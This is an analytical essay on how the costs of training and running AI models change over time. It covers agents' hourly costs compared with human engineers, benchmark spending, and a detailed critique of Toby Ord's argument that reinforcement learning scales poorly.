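Researchers also use "algorithmic progress" for a fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level. This is a different quantity from the cost of running it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Running the model takes about two per active parameter for each token it processes. Three possible improvements affect these costs differently:

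| Change, at equal quality | Training computation | Computation per token in use |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much training text | Halves | Unchanged |
| Half as many active parameters | Halves | Halves |
| Half the parameters, twice the text | Unchanged | Halves |

A pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba shows how far the two costs can diverge. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it when run as a reasoning model. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the training computation and activates about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion. Yet it cost more to use, because providers charged a similar price per token and it wrote much longer answers.

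Estimates of training progress vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the pre-training computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Their data run from 2012 to 2023, so this rate predates reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in December 2025, in a paper that combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. Their main estimate was about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. They assumed that

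capability = k × log(training computation) + algorithmic quality,

where k is the gain from a tenfold increase in computation (using base-10 logarithms). Suppose algorithmic quality rises by one point a year. If k is 1, the improvement is worth 10 times as much computation. If k is 0.5, it is worth 100 times as much. They had to estimate k from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama, which accounts for much of the wide range. Epoch AI describes the work as an early attempt.

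A separate analysis from the same month applies something like the threshold method to scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with training computation in place of price. The median trend was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x, but individual trends ranged from 2x to 30,000x. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation, lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The analysis's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

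Much of the difference between the estimates comes from which gains they include. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, while the 16x to 60x range also includes gains from post-training and distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main 2025 estimate because part of a distilled model's ability comes from computation spent on its teacher model. When they measured catching up more directly, they found a median of about 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 400x.

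Whether to include distillation depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model should include it, since the company can learn from existing models. But an estimate of how quickly better algorithms would advance the frontier with a fixed supply of chips should also count the computation that went into the teacher model. The 16x to 60x figure applies only to the first case, and even there it is probably too high. It leaves out the computation used in post-training and in generating reasoning models' longer answers, and newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

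None of these rates measures how fast the cost of running a capability falls, because a developer can halve its training costs without saving users any money.

### Scarce chips, memory and power

Even when a capability takes fewer resources to provide, its price can stay high if demand for those resources outgrows supply. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, and concluded that a shortage was probably near if those trends continued, especially for long agent sessions. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* said that demand for chips still exceeded supply.

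Suppliers can't quickly end the shortage by taking memory from other industries. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Faster growth therefore requires new factories or chips that use less of these inputs. Electricity sets a similar limit where a data centre can't get a larger grid connection. Better chips help there too. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 when serving DeepSeek V4 Pro.

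Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a task to a third each year, each year's new chips can handle about 7.5 times as many such tasks as the previous year's. Demand would then push up prices for those tasks only if demand for all AI work grew even faster, for instance because agents used far more tokens or buyers moved to harder tasks.

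Epoch expects that in a shortage, buyers who need frontier models would pay more, while everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. The everyday users wouldn't necessarily lose capability, because smaller models are improving fast enough to match today's frontier soon. A shortage could therefore raise the price of the newest capabilities while older ones continue to get cheaper. It could also have contributed to the pause in Zhu's index in early 2026, but we can't distinguish scarcity from wider margins or slower technical progress using posted prices alone.

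## The rising cost of the newest capabilities

The newest capabilities can become more expensive while older ones get cheaper, even without a shortage of chips. This happens when each new level of performance needs so much extra inference that falling prices can't make up for it. For example, suppose the cost of any fixed level falls 5x a year, and each year a new model reaches a higher level that costs 20 times as much as the previous one on the same date. The cost of the newest level then rises 4x a year.

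| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Level B | | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Level C | | | $16.00 |
| Best available | $1.00 | $4.00 | $16.00 |

The cost of each fixed level falls by a factor of 5 each year, but the cost of the best available level rises by a factor of 4 (20 ÷ 5). After two years, Level A costs 96% less, while the best available level costs 16 times as much as the best did at the start.

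### The cost of running the record-holder

*The Price of Progress* reports both trends for GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3x to 18x a year, depending on the benchmark, while the cost of a fixed score fell about 5–10x a year. Together, these rates imply that matching this year's record costs 15 to 180 times as much as matching last year's record does today. This estimate is crude because the two trends come from different sets of models, but it shows how much a buyer might save by waiting a year.

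The 3x to 18x rise in cost is a poor guide to future increases. It comes from only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark. The data also span the switch to reasoning models, which causes a large, one-time jump in cost, although costs can still rise afterwards if reasoning gets longer. Costs also started low. Among cost-frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the median cost of a full run was 8 cents.

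### How much progress came with higher spending

Scores can rise because models do better at the same cost or because more money is spent on each answer. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues compared their regression of logit scores on time and cost with one on time alone. If part of the improvement came with higher spending, the yearly gain should be smaller in the regression that holds cost constant.

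| Sample and benchmark | Data points | Yearly gain (logits) | Yearly gain at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost frontier, GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Cost frontier, mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Cost frontier, SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Record-holders, GPQA Diamond | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Record-holders, mock AIME | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| Record-holders, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

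Among cost-frontier models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant roughly halves the yearly gain, from 1.30 logits to 0.68. Starting from a score of 50%, the larger gain leads to 79% after a year and the smaller one to 66%. On the other two benchmarks, holding cost constant reduces the gain by 15% and 19%, and the SWE-bench estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

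The coefficients also suggest that cost explains more of the progress on GPQA Diamond than on the other two benchmarks because costs rose much faster there. A tenfold increase in cost went with a gain of 0.57 logits on GPQA Diamond. For the two yearly gains to differ by 0.62 logits, costs must have risen about 12x a year (0.62 ÷ 0.57 = 1.09 powers of ten). The same calculation gives a rise of only about 2x a year on each of the other benchmarks. A tenfold increase in cost went with larger gains on those two, 1.5 logits on the mock AIME and 0.73 on SWE-bench.

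Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may have improved results on the mock AIME and SWE-bench without directly raising inference costs. That would count against Ord's view that RL works mainly through longer answers, but the regressions include no measure of RL, so they can't test this suggestion.

Even on GPQA Diamond, "half" is a rough estimate. A dollar buys more inference each year, so the 0.68 logits that remain after holding spending constant still include some gains from extra computation. On the other hand, expensive models are often better trained, so the regression may count some progress from better training as an effect of spending.

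The effect also disappears among record-holders, the models that matter most for this question. On GPQA Diamond, their yearly gain is 1.00 logits with or without the cost control. But that sample of seven models is too small to rule out an effect, and the results for the five record-holders on the mock AIME implausibly imply that spending more lowers the score. The paper also compares the record-holders' gain of 1.00 with the cost-frontier models' 0.68. By that comparison, higher spending accounts for about a third of the progress instead of half.

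A simpler check supports the finding that the benchmarks differ, though it uses the same data. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best score available under various spending limits. On GPQA Diamond, progress under the limits levelled off. On the other two benchmarks, the limits made little difference, and a 10-cent run on the mock AIME could match the score a $1 run had achieved about three months earlier.

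### The hourly cost of an agent

GPQA Diamond is a fixed set of questions, so a more expensive run means more spending on the same work. It is harder to tell whether AI agents are getting more expensive for the same work, because newer agents also take on longer tasks.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had AI models attempt them. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between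 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, which is equivalent to growing 3.4x a year.

This trend leaves out what the agents cost to run, which Ord examined in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He proposed measuring an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent costs $60 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $30, however long the agent takes. Under this measure, agents become less competitive only if their costs grow faster than their time horizons.

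Ord couldn't use METR's total testing costs to answer the question, because METR often lets agents run long after their results stop improving. He instead used METR's published chart for GPT-5, which plots agents' time horizons against the money spent. On each curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only 1%.

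At their sweet spots, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). All were much cheaper than a human software engineer, at $120 an hour. Near the limits of their abilities, they cost far more:

- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much, $240 instead of $10.
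- o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. That is $525 per attempt, compared with $180 for the engineer, and half of the attempts would fail.

Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

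Ord's data don't establish that hourly costs are rising over time. He compared costs with time horizons instead of release dates, used only a few models, and calculated no trend lines or correlations, all of which he acknowledged. He also suspected that the costs for OpenAI's models, which METR had estimated from o1's, were several times too high. If o3's true cost was a third of the estimated $350 an hour, it was about $117, slightly less than the engineer's rate. Ord found the same correlation in a later METR chart that includes more models and uses token counts instead of dollars, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller there.

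METR's curves may also understate what agents can do on small budgets. They show what an agent had achieved by each point in a long run, but an agent that knew it had only $5 to spend might work differently. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure AI capability, METR (2026) says that agents and people should ideally know their budgets in advance, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

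### What happens after release

In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain objected that every model in Ord's analysis was state of the art when it came out. The analysis therefore shows what a capability costs when it is new, but not how much cheaper it becomes later. At Denain's estimated decline of 5–10x a year, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months.

Ord had allowed for such a wait, but he expected it to get longer. Suppose the hourly cost of the longest tasks agents can manage rises 3x a year, while the cost of each fixed capability falls 10x a year. Each year's rise then adds about half a year to the wait (log 3 ÷ log 10 = 0.48). Capabilities that first appear a year apart become affordable about a year and a half apart, so affordable capabilities advance at about two thirds of the speed of METR's trend. Falling prices would make the problem Ord describes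 much smaller without removing it. But if hourly costs aren't rising, the wait doesn't grow.

METR notes that new models probably make some results possible that earlier models could hardly have achieved at any price. Buyers who need those results and can pay for them are better off than before, even if the launch price is too high for most others.

### Comparing agents with people

In the same reply, Denain credited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with the point that even these initial costs should be compared with the cost of having people do the same work. Ord's hourly measure already includes this comparison. The question is whether agents' progress depends on spending a growing share of what a person would cost.

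An analysis on Redwood Research's blog capped the AI's cost at a fraction of the human cost and still found time horizons doubling about every three months, or 16x a year. If the finding is right, it suggests that agents are taking on much longer tasks mostly without losing their cost advantage. But any such comparison depends on the assumed human cost, which can vary enormously. When Kwa and colleagues compared people working on real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. An agent that cost $20 per hour of contractor work would therefore cost $100 to $360 per hour of maintainer work. If both people were paid $120 an hour, the agent would be far cheaper than the contractor but might cost more than the maintainer.

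In another July 2026 study, METR (2026) compared six models, working as agents, with people on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. This public project aims to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates from an AI judge suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster.

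METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 and then calculated its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is the better choice only below that budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

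On this problem, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were worth using over a wider range of budgets than their older ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agents were becoming less competitive with people. But the dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement costs only $1,000 in human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

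The study also doesn't isolate inference costs. Experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, while the human estimate left out computing costs. The improvements were also small. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and the speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of that gain was good enough to include.

### What long tasks cost in late 2026

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides more recent figures. It tested 15 models on 77 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment, with a limit of three hours per run. The average cost was about $48 per task, or about $23.50 without GPT-6 Astra, which cost $397 per task.

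| Model | Tasks solved (of 77) | Cost per task | Total spending per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397 | $838 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $68 | about $163 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32 | about $145 |
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $3.71 | $19 |

A task counts as solved here if the agent earned at least 95% of the available credit. The last column shows each model's total spending, including on tasks it failed, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

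Astra solved five more tasks than Sol at almost six times the cost, or roughly $5,000 for each additional task solved. The true cost difference may be smaller, because the cost given for Sol looks too low. Sol used 33.5 million tokens per task, which would cost at least $168 at the input price of $5 per million tokens listed in *EEGAgentBench*. Astra would then be at most 2.4 times as expensive.

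Most of Astra's cost came from tasks it failed to solve. An unsolved task cost $664 on average, and a solved one cost $101. Much of the difference came from running time, since a typical solution took 24 minutes and a failing run could continue for the full three hours. Later hours also cost more because the agent resends its growing history at every step. Across all 15 models, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of solutions, while the third accounted for 51% of spending and 21% of solutions. Astra found nearly all of its solutions in the first hour, so a buyer who stopped it then would lose few solutions and probably avoid most of the cost.

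Li and colleagues used list prices without any discount for cached text, so real bills could be far lower, especially for long, unsuccessful runs.

Astra costs $838 per solved task, which would pay an engineer for about seven hours at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. Astra would therefore save money on tasks that take an engineer longer than that, and it seems plausible that reproducing a published experiment would. An engineer would be cheaper than Astra for work that takes only a morning, and so would a model like Hunyuan hy4 if it could do the work.

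## Toby Ord's estimate of returns to reinforcement learning

Agents like Astra are expensive largely because they process so much text. Future models may need to process even more if extra RL mainly makes longer answers useful, rather than improving answers of the same length.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues in five steps that most further gains will require longer answers:

1. Most of the gain from RL comes from making longer reasoning useful.
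2. On OpenAI's chart for o1, scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute.
3. It therefore takes 10,000x more RL to match the gain from 100x more inference.
4. An improvement as large as the one between two GPT generations would take about 1,000,000x more RL.
5. RL compute is catching up with pre-training compute, so further large increases won't be cheap.

### Gains at the same answer length

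The evidence for step 1 is in an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. Using Epoch AI's data, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line through them. He then read off the line's score at the older model's answer length. The gap between that score and the older model's actual score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

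| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain with longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest that training and longer reasoning each contributed about half of the improvement. They measured the effect of training by switching off Sonnet 3.7's hidden reasoning. But they noted that the model still wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, so their "training" half included some benefit from length. Ord's split is better because his method removes that benefit.

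Ord's assumption about the older model is a weak point, but an error there would probably strengthen his argument. If Anthropic had also improved the underlying model in other ways, RL would account for even less of the gain at equal length. The 92% is less reliable than the other shares because the older model scored close to zero on the mock AIME, where a straight trend line can't be right. Ord reports that with S-shaped curves, the gain at equal length is still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

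The comparison covers only one pair of models, from a time when developers used little RL. Ord says it would be more informative to compare successive reasoning models, with the later one trained on ten times as much RL. Outsiders can't isolate the effect of RL in such a comparison because publicly released models also differ in other ways.

It is also hard to divide the credit between RL and inference, because without RL the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. The 28 points on MATH level 5 required both. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the RL essay asked whether Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, could have reached the same performance without most of its RL if xAI had given it 100 times as much inference. The commenter expected RL to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes more inference useful, and replied that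 this is why RL doesn't avoid higher costs per use. To get most of the benefit, users also have to pay for the longer answers.

Step 1 holds up well as a claim about who pays for early reasoning models, and Denain accepts it in his reply to Ord. It doesn't show that RL is unimportant, since the longer answers would have been much less useful without RL.

### The o1 chart

Step 2 depends on two scatter plots in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per question, one against the compute used for RL training and the other against the compute used to answer. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

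Ord worked out that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and more RL raises it from about 33% to 66%. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference and 16.5 for each tenfold increase in RL.

In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain objected that the axes have no numbers, that the slopes come from a small number of points, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. The missing numbers matter least, and the other two objections still stand. Ord's revised paper, from November 2025, reproduces a version of the chart on which OpenAI marked the relative amounts of compute, and those marks confirm the factor of 100. The absolute amounts are still secret, but a slope on a logarithmic axis doesn't depend on them.

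The evidence for the inference slope is better than the evidence for the RL slope. Ord found about the same rise, from 20% to 80% with 100x more inference, for Sonnet 3.7 on a mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He acknowledges that some models and tests show a plateau below 80% or a different slope, often a worse one. For RL he had training curves from only one company, on one kind of test. He infers that other companies' RL doesn't scale notably better because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. But similar results could come from different combinations of RL, data and pre-training, so this is weak evidence about the RL slope.

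The chart also doesn't show how long o1's answers were at each stage of training. RL often makes answers longer. In DeepSeek's paper on R1, which Ord cites in the forum discussion, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If o1's answers also grew, and OpenAI didn't hold their length fixed, the RL curve includes some of the benefit of extra inference. The RL curve at a fixed answer length would then be less than half as steep as the inference curve.

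"Inference" also means something narrower here than it usually does. Denain notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out other ways of using more of it, such as making many attempts and picking the best, and suggests that the returns to inference may be even better than Ord thinks. OpenAI's own results for o1 on AIME don't support that:

| How o1 answered | Score | RL increase for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
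| One attempt | 74% | |
| Most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% | about 6x |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a scoring model | 93% | about 150x |

The last column extends the RL curve on the logit scale, so it is only a rough guide. On these numbers, repeated attempts improved performance less per unit of compute than RL did. Ord's ratio describes longer chains of thought, and once lengthening them stops helping, further inference may well improve performance less per unit of compute than further training.

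### How 10,000x follows from half the slope

The calculation behind step 3 is short. If 100x more RL produces a certain gain, the RL needed for a larger gain is

RL multiple = 100^(gain wanted ÷ gain from 100x more RL).

Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, which makes the ratio of the gains 2 and the multiple 10,000x. With his unrounded readings, the target gain is 60 points (20% to 80%) and 100x more RL yields 33 points, so the multiple is about 4,300x. Measured in logits, the two gains are 2.77 and 1.37, and the multiple is about 11,000x.

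Small errors in reading the chart matter more than the choice of scale:

| RL curve runs from | RL multiple, using percentage points | RL multiple, using logits |
|---|---|---|
| 33% to 66% (Ord's reading) | 4,300x | 11,000x |
| 30% to 70% | 1,000x | 1,900x |
| 36% to 63% | 28,000x | 100,000x |

Moving each end of the curve by three or four points changes the answer by a factor of about 50 in logits. Errors in the inference curve have a similar effect. If that curve ran from 25% to 75%, the multiple would drop from 11,000x to about 1,600x.

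AIME is too small a test for differences of a few percentage points to mean much. The 2024 competition had two exams of 15 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI can reduce random variation by having the model answer each question many times, but a different set of 30 questions could still have produced a somewhat different slope.

The 10,000x figure is therefore best read as somewhere between 1,000x and 100,000x, for one company's methods in 2024. Even 1,000x is ten times the 100x increase in inference, so Ord is still right that o1 gained considerably less on AIME from a given increase in RL than from the same proportional increase in thinking time. Denain agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, inference often seems more efficient.

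### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

Ord checked his estimate against a chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3, the successor to o1. The chart uses another version of AIME and covers a longer range of RL, with three orders of magnitude for o1 and one more for o3. Over that range, the score rises from about 26% to 88%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400x more RL if the slope is measured in percentage points, or 4,500x if it is measured in logits. Both are close to Ord's figure.

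This is his best check, because the longer range makes the slope less sensitive to small errors in reading the chart. But it isn't fully independent. Three quarters of the range comes from o1, so much of the chart probably repeats the earlier evidence. Using the last part requires assuming that o3 differed from o1 only in its amount of RL.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that. It attributes o3's gains mainly to further RL but also mentions that one later version of o3 had fresher training data. OpenAI doesn't publish a full list of the differences between the models. If some of o3's improvement came from better data or a better starting model, RL contributed less than the chart suggests, and the true multiple is higher than 10,000x.

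Ord's other checks compare how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. If scores rise half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute, 10x more RL should raise them as much as about 3x more inference (the square root of 10). OpenAI used about 10x as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's results. But this check is even more sensitive to small errors than the slopes are. Matching 100x more inference would take about 4 million times more RL if the true token saving was 2x, but only about 700x more if it was 5x.

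GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord says this would fit a further 10x increase in RL, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the increase, so the comparison can't test the rule. If OpenAI used only 3x more RL, the same saving would mean that scaling RL is as effective as scaling inference. If it used 100x more, matching a 100x increase in inference would take 100 million times more RL.

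The token savings also support Denain, because if 10x more RL lets a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, RL is one of the reasons a fixed capability gets cheaper. Ord recognises this benefit. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it spent on RL, but he supposes, as an example, that RL grew from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute between o1 and o3. Total training compute would then have risen by only about 1.1x, which he calls a great deal for a company with so many users. Higher bills come from running the improved model for longer to do things the old one couldn't.

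OpenAI's work on programming contests illustrates both effects. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave o1 extra RL on programming and built an elaborate system around it, called o1-ioi. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped and ranked them, and submitted up to 50 per problem, scoring 213 points out of 600. OpenAI later tested o3, which had more RL, on the same problems. It scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, with only about 1,000 candidates per problem and a much simpler selection rule. But OpenAI's paper doesn't report total token use, and the rule was to submit the attempts that had used the most compute, which suggests that long reasoning was still valuable.

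### Whether newer RL has a steeper curve

Denain's most important objection is that o1's slope may be out of date. RL was a small part of the training cost when OpenAI made o1 and o3, so the company had little reason to use RL compute efficiently. Since then, developers have probably improved their methods, especially by building better and more varied training tasks. He points out that in experiments at a much smaller scale, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another.

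Doubling the slope would halve the orders of magnitude of RL needed for a given gain, so the 10,000x in Ord's estimate would become 100x and RL would be as effective as inference. An improvement that only shifted the curve would leave the 10,000x unchanged.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the slope for frontier models has doubled. Denain infers the improvement from incentives and the smaller experiments, and has no newer curve to compare with OpenAI's. His objection is a good reason not to use o1's slope to predict the returns to RL in 2027, but it doesn't show that the returns have become good.

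He also notes that developers have put much of their effort into applying RL to new subjects instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. This complicates any comparison of successive models. If a developer uses ten times as much RL but spreads it over ten subjects, each subject may get no more than before, and a modest gain in mathematics would be weak evidence of how well RL scales. AIME scores can no longer settle this either, because leading models now get nearly every question right.

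In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), published the same month as Denain's reply, Ord drew a less optimistic conclusion from the choice of subjects. RL works on skills with checkable answers that companies care enough about to train, so he thinks benchmarks now overstate progress on everything else. In an early example from OpenAI's announcement of o1, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to the older GPT-4o on mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some writing tasks. A slope measured on AIME may therefore understate what modern RL can do in mathematics and overstate what it does for tasks that are hard to mark automatically.

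### Why RL might scale poorly

Ord originally connected the shallow slope to how little information RL provides. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RL with checkable answers, it may generate thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

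A LessWrong commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob pointed out that Ord's explanation can't account for the shallower slope of the RL curve. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training, its curve would be further to the right but rise just as steeply. A shallower slope requires RL to become less efficient as training goes on. Ord conceded that his explanation was not "quite the right shape" for the evidence.

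He and Jacob then found a possible mechanism. Suppose answers get longer in proportion to the number of training steps, roughly as they did for DeepSeek's R1. Each step then takes more compute than the one before, and total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100x more compute allows only 10x more steps. If the model's score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with compute as it would if answers stayed the same length.

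Ord warned that this calculation rests on some fairly large assumptions. If it is broadly right, the poor slope results partly from how developers run the training, and they could improve the slope by controlling the length of answers. Jacob also expected better training data to help. Early on, it was easy to add compute to a small RL budget without improving the data to match. As compute becomes the larger expense, companies have more reason to spend on data too. Jacob thought the effect Ord had found was real but would turn out to be less extreme.

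### The million-fold estimate

For step 4, Ord compares RL with pre-training. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100x more pre-training compute than the model before. He uses an estimate from two earlier studies that 100x more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000x more inference compute. If matching each factor of 10 in inference compute takes a factor of 100 in RL compute, then matching 1,000x more inference compute takes 100 × 100 × 100, or 1,000,000x, more RL compute.

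Any error in the slope grows when the calculation extends it from two orders of magnitude of inference to three:

| Assumption about the RL curve | RL to match 100x inference | RL for a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|---|
| Half as steep as inference (Ord) | 10,000x | 1,000,000x |
| From 30% to 70%, in logits | 1,900x | 81,000x |
| From 36% to 63%, in logits | 100,000x | 32,000,000x |
| As steep as inference | 100x | 1,000x |

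The exchange rate between training and inference is uncertain too. One of the two studies, by Andy Jones in 2021, used programs that play board games. The other, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, dates from 2023, before reasoning models. If 100x more training were worth only 100x more inference, Ord's slope would imply that a GPT-sized jump takes 10,000x more RL instead of 1,000,000x. Jacob guessed that the RL multiple would be the pre-training multiple raised to a power of 1.5 to 2, so matching a 100x increase in pre-training would take 1,000x to 10,000x more RL. Ord's figures imply a power of 3.

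Ord calls the million-fold figure an educated guess, and it is the weakest number in his argument. He multiplies an uncertain slope by a conversion rate taken from other kinds of systems, then assumes that different kinds of training can produce the same "GPT-sized jump". It is not obvious that any amount of training the model to keep working on a proof for an hour, as RL can, is equivalent to teaching it the vocabulary of thousands of subjects, as pre-training can.

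### The end of cheap increases

Step 5 depends much less on the o1 chart. While RL is a tiny share of training, a developer can multiply it many times without noticing much difference in the bill. Once it matches pre-training, that is no longer possible. If pre-training costs 1 unit, the totals are as follows:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
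| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Each row uses ten times as much RL as the one above. Under Ord's rule, each step gives the same improvement, equivalent to about 3x more inference, but the cost of that improvement rises steeply after the third row.

A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that xAI had already reached the third row, with about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it by November 2025 but were probably close. These are rough judgments based on a marketing video and the companies' general reputation, which makes the timing uncertain but not the arithmetic.

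Ord says that, starting from the third row, 1,000,000x more RL would require 1,000,000x the total training cost. The correct figure is about 500,000x, because RL is only half of the starting total. The difference hardly matters, because xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and multiplying that by either figure gives an unrealistic number of chips (100 billion or 200 billion).

Ord softened his claims about future progress over time. In the October 2025 essay, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, from a further 10x of RL. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10x or 100x. He had also suggested that the industry "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. After a commenter on LessWrong objected, Ord agreed that this sounded stronger than he intended and changed it to "may be losing". In the February 2026 discussion,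 he estimated that RL could grow about 10x before it matched pre-training and another 10x after that, since OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a training run of that size.

Ord's estimate leaves room for substantial progress, since he reads the o1 chart as showing that 100x more RL raised the AIME score from 33% to 66%. He expected only slight slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing" from 2027, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute him.

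Further RL may still be a good investment after the cheap increases end. Suppose a model at the third row costs $1 billion to train. Ten times as much RL would add $4.5 billion. If the new model needs only a third as many tokens for the same work, the developer would recover the added cost on work that would have required about $6.75 billion of inference with the old model. A large provider might spend that much on inference, but a small one wouldn't. This calculation uses Ord's exchange rate, and a steeper RL curve would lower the break-even point.

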